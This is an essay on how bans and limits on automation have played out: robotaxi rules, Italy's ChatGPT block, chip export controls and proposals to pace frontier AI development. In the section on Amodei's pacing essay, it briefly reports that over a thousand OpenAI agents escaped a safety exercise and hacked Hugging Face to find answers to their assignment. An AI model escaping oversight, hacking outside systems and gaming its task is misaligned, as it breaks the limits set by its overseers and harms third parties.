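Meanwhile, driverless freight began in Texas. Kodiak, based in Mountain View, California, started driverless deliveries in the West Texas oilfields in late 2024. Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston the following spring. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, even though Texas law didn't require one.

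California's limit on driverless trucks is the best American example of a limit that sent deployment to another state, since a trucking company can choose which highway to start on. But Texas also has long, dry, busy freight routes, so it would have been a likely place to start under any California law.

### Places that said yes and places that haven't

Waymo's position in the main cities looks like this:

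| City | Waymo's service | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | Driverless rides for the public since 2020 | State |
| San Francisco | Paid driverless rides at all hours since 2023 | State agencies |
| Los Angeles | Open to everyone since 2024 | State agencies |
| Austin, Atlanta | Since 2025 | State |
| New York | Tested with a person at the wheel | State and city |
| Minneapolis | Testing with a person at the wheel since late 2025 | Unsettled |
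| Boston | Returned in 2026 to test | State, and perhaps city |
| Chicago | Mapping | State |

The table covers few cities, and Waymo chose the easy ones first. Those with service all have mild winters, while those without it all get snow. In its post on Boston, Waymo describes testing its newest system in some of the country's snowiest cities to prepare for winter service. Some of Boston's wait would therefore have happened under any law. The fairest comparison for Boston or Minneapolis is a snowy city in a state that allows the service, such as Denver or Detroit, where Waymo has announced plans. Any difference between their launch dates and Boston's would be a much better estimate of the adoption lag than the years since service began in Phoenix.

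No direct evidence shows that companies took cars meant for one city and sent them to another. Five days after Hochul's withdrawal, Waymo opened its service to selected riders in four more cities in Texas and Florida, but it had planned those launches long before. More likely, a refusal just removes a city from the list of possible next launches. While Waymo has fewer cars than it could use, it can run in Dallas any car it can't run in Boston, so it loses little. It will lose more from refusals once it has filled the open cities, or if New York, the country's largest market, stays closed.

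Driverless-car depots can also move to another town, even though the rides can't. Santa Monica's council voted 6–0 in November 2025 to end overnight hours at Waymo's charging stations, after neighbors complained about headlights and beeping. A judge's order closed the stations the following August, but passengers in Santa Monica can still call a car that charges elsewhere. That same week Culver City, a few miles away, declined to pause approvals of such sites, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026).

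### China, the Gulf and South Korea

In the summer of 2024, taxi drivers and a taxi company in Wuhan complained to the city about Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. It had about 400 cars there and charged as little as 4 yuan for a trip that cost 18 or more in an ordinary taxi. The complaints spread widely online, but officials didn't ban the service. By October 2025, Apollo Go was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides across all its cities in its busiest weeks.

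China instead controls the pace through permits. Local governments decide how many robotaxis can run and where, and the national government approves new kinds of vehicle slowly. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models, which still need a person ready to take over, for use on set roads.

China also has a weak form of mandatory-worker rule. Under trial guidelines that the transport ministry published in December 2023, fully driverless taxis can operate with remote staff, but there should be at least one person for every three cars. If a driver costs $6 an hour, the company saves nothing under a rule like Minneapolis's. Under the Chinese rule, it pays $2 per car and saves $4, so it still has a good reason to automate, while about a third of the paid hours remain. The official reason for the rule is safety, so the government can easily relax the ratio as the cars improve.

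Chinese companies have meanwhile expanded to the Gulf. WeRide, a robotaxi developer from Guangzhou, started a service with Uber in Abu Dhabi in December 2024 and removed the safety operators from some cars about a year later. In 2025, Baidu agreed with Dubai's transport authority to bring in 100 vehicles at first and 1,000 by 2028. Most Gulf taxi drivers are foreign workers without a vote or a union, and the governments control much of the taxi trade, so hardly anyone had the power to resist.

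Chinese driverless-car companies were still growing in China as they expanded abroad, so restrictions at home didn't push them out. Higher fares abroad were one attraction. An American rule of January 2025 against Chinese software in connected cars also closed the richest market to them. The rule was meant to protect national security, but it redirected investment toward countries that were open, as a ban meant to protect jobs could.

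South Korea is the best-known case of the taxi industry slowing a competing service. After years of protests against ride-hailing, in which several drivers killed themselves, parliament passed a law in 2020 that ended Tada, a popular van service. Seoul has since allowed only a handful of robotaxis, with a safety driver on board. In 2025 the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, argued that protecting taxi drivers was holding back the technology and suggested buying out their licenses.

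A buyout makes sense because a Seoul taxi license can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Robotaxis threaten both the job and the savings of an owner-driver near retirement, and compensation would remove much of the reason to resist. Taxi politics is only one cause of the delay. Korean developers are also smaller than Waymo or Baidu, and limits on exporting detailed maps have made the country harder for foreign firms to operate in.

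### Has any refusal slowed the technology worldwide?

Local limits have probably not slowed the development of driverless vehicles by much. Driverless trips grew tenfold during the two years when New York, Massachusetts and other places kept their limits, and Chinese operators also grew quickly. Developers in California, Texas and China had enough passengers, roads and money to keep improving their systems without those places.

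The regulatory decision that did the most damage to the industry was unrelated to jobs. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless unit, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information. Cruise halted operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The industry lost one of its two American leaders, but the other, Waymo, kept expanding, so even this decision may have slowed the technology only slightly.

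Invention could still suffer if many large markets all refused to allow driverless vehicles at the same time. So far, too few places have refused, and the companies' owners are too rich, for any such effect to be visible.

### What does the delay cost in crashes?

By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, they had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injury, 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag, and 93 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. De Rugy, who reports these figures, notes that they are based on small numbers of serious crashes. For example, if human drivers would have had 50 such crashes and Waymo had 3, the reduction would be 94 percent, but three more Waymo crashes would lower it to 88 percent. The exact figure could therefore change, but Waymo would still be much safer.

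The figures also cover only streets that Waymo has mapped, and the company chose the comparison. Other evidence mostly agrees with it:

- The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars get into fewer crashes than human-driven ones, according to Rogelberg.
- The reinsurer Swiss Re found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Stossel presents this as the judgment of an industry with its own money at stake, but Swiss Re did the study together with Waymo.
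- A Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner and prominent skeptic, first reported that Waymo was less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. It retracted the report after Waymo pointed out errors. The revised version found 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer serious or fatal ones, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*.

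The Hunter result is the most persuasive because its researchers had hoped to show the opposite. Its weakness is that it compares Waymo's record in other cities with that of drivers in New York, where traffic is slower and denser.

Crash rates leave out some problems. Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut in December 2025, and a robotaxi can cause harm by delaying a fire engine. Cities that cite safety have a reasonable case for rules about emergencies, but the crash data offer little support for requiring a driver.

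The number of lives robotaxis could save in any one city is still small. In 2025, 36,640 people died on American roads, or about 1.1 for every 100 million miles. If 1,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 50 million miles. Human drivers would cause about half a death over that distance. A city that keeps out a fleet that size for two years would therefore have roughly one more death, plus a larger number of additional serious injuries. This estimate may be too high, because the national average includes rural highways, which are deadlier than city streets.

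The harm from delaying driverless cars grows with the amount of driving they would do. If they did a tenth of all American driving with the same safety record, they would prevent about 3,400 deaths a year. That would take some 330 billion miles a year, about 1,500 times what Waymo had driven in total by March 2026. Delay now matters mostly if it postpones driving at that scale, and there is little sign that local refusals have done so.

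An opinion piece by Human Progress cites industry modeling in which driverless cars save 3,900 lives in Britain by 2040, after taking 20 to 24 percent of the market. That is about 16 percent of the 24,000 or so road deaths Britain would have over 15 years at its current rate of about 1,600 a year. The estimate looks too high if the cars reach a fifth of the market only at the end of that period.

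### What happens to drivers' earnings?

There is much less evidence about how robotaxis affect drivers than about how they affect crashes. Unions say that robotaxis have already cut the number of trips available to drivers, but they have offered little data. No careful study seems to have separated the effect of robotaxis on drivers' pay from other influences, such as changes in Uber's and Lyft's commissions, the arrival of new drivers, and shifts in demand with the local economy.

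A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis making 500,000 trips a week averages 125 trips per car. A person who drives 40 hours a week and completes two trips an hour makes 80. By this rough estimate, each robotaxi replaces about 1.5 full-time drivers, and the whole fleet about 6,000, if none of the trips are new. That is a small number nationally, since robotaxis had less than 1 percent of the American ride-hailing market in 2025, though Goldman Sachs expects about 8 percent by 2030. The share of work lost must already be much larger in San Francisco, where Waymo has had years to grow.

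By the same arithmetic, replacing the 100,000 drivers Sepulveda worries about would take around 64,000 robotaxis, sixteen times Waymo's present fleet. The fleet grew almost sixfold in about 20 months, and at that rate it would be sixteen times larger in under three years. Growth will probably slow, but drivers have good reason to want a plan before the fleet gets that large.

Price competition has been milder than the drivers feared. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that the average Waymo trip in San Francisco in spring 2025 cost about $20, against $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. Robotaxis were taking passengers who would pay extra to ride without a driver, which limits how far they pull down fares. Drivers will face more price competition if the cars get cheaper.

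Supporters of the technology argue that new jobs will make up for the lost ones. De Rugy points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and tellers moved on to selling and advising. The comparison suits truck drivers better than taxi drivers, since truckers also load, secure and hand over freight, while a taxi driver's job is nearly all driving. Robotaxi companies hire cleaners, mechanics and remote staff, but if they needed close to 1.5 workers per car, they would save little by removing the driver.

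## Can one country restrict an AI service or the computing behind it?

Unlike a robotaxi, which has to be in Boston to carry passengers there, a chatbot can serve Boston from a data center almost anywhere. In the terms used earlier for looms, *t*, the cost of supplying the home market from outside, is close to zero for software. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a contract and one who uses AI charges $40. If a country bans AI translation, its businesses can save $60 by emailing the contract to a translator abroad who uses AI. Its own translators can also get around the ban by reaching the AI service through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country for a few dollars a month. A national ban can therefore send work to foreign firms without stopping the use of AI at home.

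Governments have more control over the company that sells the service, and over the computers that run it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, four months after OpenAI released it. The authority acted over privacy, not jobs, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

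The block came with almost no warning, so economists could compare Italians' work just before and just after it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the change in activity among 1,786 users in Italy with the change among 6,407 users in Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half over the first two business days, then recovered.

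The fall of one half is small in absolute terms because releases are rare. These users published one on about 2.4 percent of days, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. With roughly 960 such users in Italy, that is about 23 fewer releases over two days. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, nor did any measure for users who listed no organization.

Italians also started looking for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point scale, and the gap closed over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where a user is connecting from, rose by about a tenth that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers lost two days finding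 a way around the block and then went back to work. Some may instead have gone back to coding without ChatGPT, or used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models that Italy hadn't blocked.

The two economists later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and the main result changed. The new paper covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and leaves out the Easter holiday. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the block, probably because ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code and beginners were slow to notice.

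*Beyond Code* (2025) also uses the Italian block and finds an immediate 8.7 percent fall in developers' productivity. It points out that such estimates are too small because they include people who evaded the block and never lost access. If a quarter of Italian users got around the block, the fall among the rest would have been 11.6 percent (8.7 ÷ 0.75).

These studies disagree on whether the block helped or hurt. Their results have limited relevance to a ban today because the model was new and unreliable, the block lasted less than a month, and people could still use other AI tools. None of the studies measured employment, which would hardly have changed in that time.

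Evasion also depends on whether people already use the service being blocked. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper cites two studies of Chinese internet users. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that China's sudden block on Instagram pushed many people to use circumvention tools. But Chen and Yang (2019) found that free access to the uncensored internet did not, by itself, make people want uncensored news. A government would therefore probably find it easier to block an AI service that few people use yet than one that many rely on every day.

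OpenAI responded to Italy's block, even though users there could evade it, because the company wanted to operate in Italy legally. A job-protecting rule could put the same pressure on employers. A freelancer using a VPN would be very hard to detect, but a bank that secretly replaced 1,000 clerks with AI would have to hide it from staff, auditors and unions. Such a rule would probably work fairly well inside large firms, but it would do much less for workers whose output customers can buy from abroad.

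### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Computing looks easier to restrict, because data centers are large buildings that need land, water and a power connection. In 2019 Singapore told the industry it was pausing the growth of data centers. IMDA, the government agency that regulates the sector, listed the concerns as land, water, energy and carbon emissions in *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022). Data centers employ few people once they are built, so jobs gave the government little reason to restrict or encourage them. Companies still finished some existing projects and expansions during the pause, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

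The data centre industry in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, grew quickly afterwards. The table uses figures from JLL (2025), a property consultancy, and later JLL estimates in AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The Singapore figures come from Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, and *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), a fact sheet from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB).

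| Date | Singapore | Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Pause begins | |
| 2021 | Pause continues | 10 megawatts (MW) of capacity |
| July 2022 | Government invites applications again | |
| 2023 | Four applicants win 80 MW | |
| 2025 | At least 200 MW more on offer, from December | About 500 MW (projected) |
| July 2026 | | About 875 MW, with plans to reach 7,000 |

AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, puts Johor's gain from the pause at $35 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba all invested there.

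The pause certainly sent some building to Johor, but it probably doesn't account for all $35 billion. Johor had only 10 MW two years into the pause, and most of its growth came after Singapore had reopened. Some of that growth could still be a delayed effect, since data centers take time to build. But Singapore is also one of the most expensive places in the world to build them, and Johor offered cheap land, good cable connections and government support just as demand for AI computing rose sharply. Singapore is too small to have ever hosted 7,000 MW. The pause more likely moved a few hundred megawatts and helped make Johor the obvious place for the rest.

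Singapore's pause on new data centers did not limit the use of AI or cloud services there, because a data center in Johor, Malaysia, can serve the city almost as quickly as one inside it.

Johor has since set limits of its own. In late 2025 it banned two types of data center that can need up to 50 million liters of water a day, and new projects must show where their electricity will come from. A property analyst told Reuters that more investors were asking about Thailand. If every crowded location sets limits in turn, construction moves elsewhere without slowing much overall.

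### Chips, and renting them abroad

The United States has tried to limit computing in another country by restricting sales of advanced AI chips. Its purpose is national security, but the method resembles Britain's old ban on exporting machinery. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has required licenses to sell such chips to China. In November 2023 it extended the requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and official guidance from May 2026 confirmed that this still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, moving them from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm.

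Chinese firms found that they could legally rent time on Nvidia chips they couldn't buy, because the rule didn't cover renting. A Malaysian data center could legally import the chips and sell time on them to a customer in Beijing. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot was also looking for Nvidia computing from cloud companies in Europe, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

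A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the gap. BIS (2026) said it would stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. This applies anywhere in the world, and also when a data center starts serving such customers later.
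- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach that level.
- Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by about February 17, 2027.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license now, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

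A company could rent 500 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at every one. That would be enough to run a finished model for customers, since each chatbot reply needs only a few chips. It would work much less well for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together. The rule should therefore slow the development of Chinese models more than their use.

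The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports early signs of this, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot, which has usually released a major model every six months, expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now need until early 2027 or later.

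If each release brings the same improvement, doubling the time between releases would mean Moonshot needs two years to make one year's progress. But the doubling is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot could make bigger improvements in fewer releases. Z.AI's delay also began before the rule, and one of the people blamed it partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's improving defenses against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Computing was also already short. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July because it didn't have enough, according to Shen (2026), *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

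Chinese developers are also learning to need less computing power. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Shortages encourage this kind of work, so part of the delay may be temporary.

Some companies may break the rules. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold 256 chips, which is useful but far too few to replace a large overseas data center. Smuggling works better for small amounts because big clusters are hard to supply, power and hide.

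### What the chip rule costs the host countries

The United States can't inspect every data center in Johor, so it needs Malaysia's help. On November 24 it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related firms over the risk that they were diverting chips. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's government told data centers not to serve these firms. Malaysia has a lot to lose whether or not it cooperates. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was its largest foreign investor, ahead of China.

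One person who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never exist. Some of it might not have existed anyway, since the person said developers had reserved electricity early to lock in the price. Existing data centers can look for other customers, and The Business Times reported that some in Asia were approaching American clients. It also reported that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. If the chips go to American developers instead, the rule changes who gets the computing more than how much AI development happens worldwide.

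President Trump also wants to keep American companies from building data centers overseas. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that they could bring home only about 36 percent of their overseas capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Some services need to be close to their users, some countries restrict where companies can keep data, and the United States is short of power. This rough figure, from an investment note, suggests that much of the world's computing is harder to move than ribbon was.

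### Tasks that only a person may do

Some laws reserve a task for people instead of restricting the AI service itself. In August 2025 Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but not to make treatment decisions or to talk to clients in their place. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The state's licensing department said the law would protect patients and also the jobs of mental health workers, so the ban is partly motivated by employment. Nevada passed a similar law the same year.

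The Illinois law led the maker of Ash, an app designed for therapy, to block users in the state, while other developers waited to see how officials would interpret it. But people in Illinois can still, without a VPN, discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist. The law may therefore have pushed some people from specialized apps to general ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how these laws affected therapists' jobs or pay. The effect is probably small so far, because many American therapists have waiting lists and would have plenty of clients without the laws. The laws could matter more if clinics and insurers became willing to pay for AI treatment, because they hold licenses and sign contracts and so can't ignore the law as easily as a person using AI on a phone can.

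How much work such a rule preserves for people depends on what it requires them to do. Since 2025 California has required a licensed clinician, rather than software alone, to decide when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. That decision could involve a careful review or a quick signature. In 2023 the news site ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected about 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, the decisions would take one doctor 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. If each review had to last ten minutes, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for those two months.

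## What does the record imply for proposals to slow AI?

Most of the bans covered so far aimed to protect jobs, and they usually limited the use of existing machines. Most of the 2026 proposals to slow AI aim at safety and would limit the development of new models. Both differences affect how far the history applies to these proposals.

### The proposals

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a set level of capability. In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not yet ask anyone to pace AI development.

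Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said AI was advancing much faster because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

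In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block dangerous models. A "speed limit" would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and it delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

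*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill sponsored by two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, would go much further. It has not become law, but it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It doesn't specify which humans, so the ban might cover models already on sale.

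Fewer proposals are motivated by job losses, and those that are usually cite other concerns too. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict chip exports to countries that lack laws against existential risks and laws to protect workers. Several unions, including the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside safety groups such as Pause AI.

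Anthropic treats AI's economic effects and its dangers as separate problems. Its June economic plan, as described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), contains capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, none of which would slow AI.

| Proposal or law | Aim | What it would limit | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Safety | Nothing yet | Not stated |
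| Amodei's outline | Safety | Development, and the release of dangerous models | 60 to 90 days or more for each much stronger model |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Safety | Development and use | Permanent ban, plus a temporary pause |
| Sanders's data center bill | Safety, workers and other concerns | New computing capacity | Until Congress passes a law |
| Illinois therapy law | Patients' safety and jobs | Use | No end date |
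| Minneapolis monitor rule (vetoed) | Jobs and safety | Use | No end date |

### Why the aim matters

A jobs rule for a service tied to one place, such as the Minneapolis plan for robotaxi monitors, can succeed even if no other city adopts it, because companies can't move the rides elsewhere.

If a safety rule stops the United States from building a dangerous kind of AI and another country builds it, Americans may face the same danger. The towns that refused the ribbon loom lost an industry when it went to Basel. If dangerous AI development moves abroad, the country that refused it also loses an industry, and it may not gain any safety, especially if the new developers are less careful.

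A safety rule on how AI is used, such as a requirement that robotaxis make way for fire engines, protects the city that adopts it, whatever other cities do.

Where output can be traded across borders, limits on developing AI could protect jobs better than limits on using it. A country that bans AI translation loses the work to foreign translators who use AI. But if the few companies that build the best models all slow down, translators everywhere have more time. That delay may still be too short to help them.

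The reason for keeping a rule can also change. New Jersey's legislators banned self-service gasoline because of fire hazards, and politicians now defend the ban as a way to save attendants' jobs. If an AI safety rule requires human staff, politicians could likewise defend it as a way to save jobs and keep it after the danger that justified it has passed.

### How much delay would a waiting period cause?

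A 90-day wait delays a developer by less than 90 days. Suppose a new model would speed up research by half. During the wait, the developer does 90 days' worth of work at the old speed instead of 135. It makes up the missing 45 days' worth in 30 days at the new speed, so the wait delays it by 30 days. If the model doubled the speed, the delay would be 45 days. Each much stronger model brings another wait, and the delays add up.

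Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the total with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The figures are the middle of a wide range:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

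Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's research continued in the meantime. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose customers over a six-week delay that barely changes when powerful AI arrives.

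The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait are probably too high, because Lifland assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could release ten updates, each 5 percent better than the last and too small to trigger a wait, and end up with a model 63 percent better. India's limits on mills had a similar gap, which small powerloom workshops filled. A regulator could close the gap in Amodei's rule by comparing each update with the last model that went through a wait.

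Even a five-month delay, the higher estimate, would do little for workers, because it is only about 4 percent of the gap between the slow and fast paths in Levy Yeyati's model. The models of optimally slow automation may justify some delay, but safety proposals of this size wouldn't provide enough.

### Would a long restriction hold?

Many people doubt that governments could hold AI back for long. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where they consider whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times as fast as rich economies grow today. Regulation is one of nine reasons they consider why it might not. They conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic impact but is unlikely to hold it back for several decades.

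Governments have some control over AI development. Training the best models takes enormous amounts of computing, which is hard to hide, and a frightening accident could make governments willing to act. But a ban would have to last for decades and cover most of the world. AI that could do most human work would be worth far more than any recent invention and could bring military advantages, so governments would have strong reasons to break the ban or let companies break it.

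Enforcement would also get harder. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ calculations to train today would need a tenth as many in two and a half to four and a half years. A fixed limit on training compute would allow stronger models each year. If regulators kept lowering the limit, they would have to watch more and smaller sites. Erdil and Besiroglu see no obvious floor on the computing needed, because the human brain learns with little energy and data.

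Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical evidence is Britain's old limits on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which people widely evaded. They conclude that these limits did not meaningfully slow the spread of British technology.

Britain's laws to keep foreigners from using its machines are weaker evidence than has been suggested, because nobody has measured how long they delayed foreign mills. They were also closer to American chip controls than to Amodei's waiting period, since Britain's own factories ran the machines at full speed. Parliament never tried to slow British mills, which would have been the nearest equivalent to pacing.

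Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has worked imperfectly and has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Supporters of pacing could take some comfort from that comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of the weapons, as well as treaties, discouraged countries from building them.

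Their argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay of some months. Everything they say is compatible with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries have delayed, abandoned or never built more strategically promising technologies than people think, including some that seemed inevitable at the time. He has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need further study.

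Some cases may not involve restraint at all. For example, electric cars lost to gasoline cars in the early twentieth century mainly because batteries were poor. As with a loom ban, the test in each case is whether anyone would have gone ahead with the technology without the restriction.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people who fear someone will build a disastrous machine often try to build a safer one first, when they could also try to stop anyone from building it. Grace points to human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which countries have barely pursued even without a binding worldwide agreement. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, China imprisoned him, and other countries did not rush to catch up.

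Cloning offers companies little profit and repels most people, while AI already earns a lot of money and has more than a billion users. AI is more like the ribbon loom in this respect, so the cloning example probably makes slowing AI look easier than it would be.

Genetic engineering in the 1970s is a closer parallel, because it was useful and its own developers asked for caution. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The halt held until scientists met at Asilomar, California, in early 1975 to discuss safety rules. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that many of them depended on the same public funders.

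The US government's research guidelines, issued in 1976, were harder to enforce. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its experiment to a British military laboratory, which had the high-security facilities the rules required. A rival team working with Genentech, a California start-up, succeeded first that year by using synthetic DNA, which the rules didn't cover. The government soon loosened the rules as scientists became less worried, and the industry grew quickly.

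### Would a slowdown give China the lead?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down but does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company alone would mainly "change who the front-runner is", Dawn reported. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if other countries did too, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

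History gives some support to the objection that slowing AI in one country would move it elsewhere. When London's dockers refused to handle containers for two years, the trade moved to Felixstowe and stayed there. But whether a country would lose its lead in AI depends on how long the delay lasts.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. A waiting period that delays them by five months leaves them three months ahead. If tighter chip rules also delay the Chinese companies by two months, the lead is five months. But a three-year delay would put China more than two years ahead unless China slowed down too.

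One reply from people who favor slowing AI is that there are few leading developers and most are American. A US law would cover all the American ones, so none of them would lose ground to another. Voluntary agreements are harder, since Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's help. A US law would still not cover Chinese developers.

Another reply is that the United States can slow China through the chip supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. No engineer could rebuild a chip factory from memory the way Samuel Slater could rebuild a cotton mill. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the American lead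 leaves room for reasonable precautions and backs three bills to tighten chip controls.

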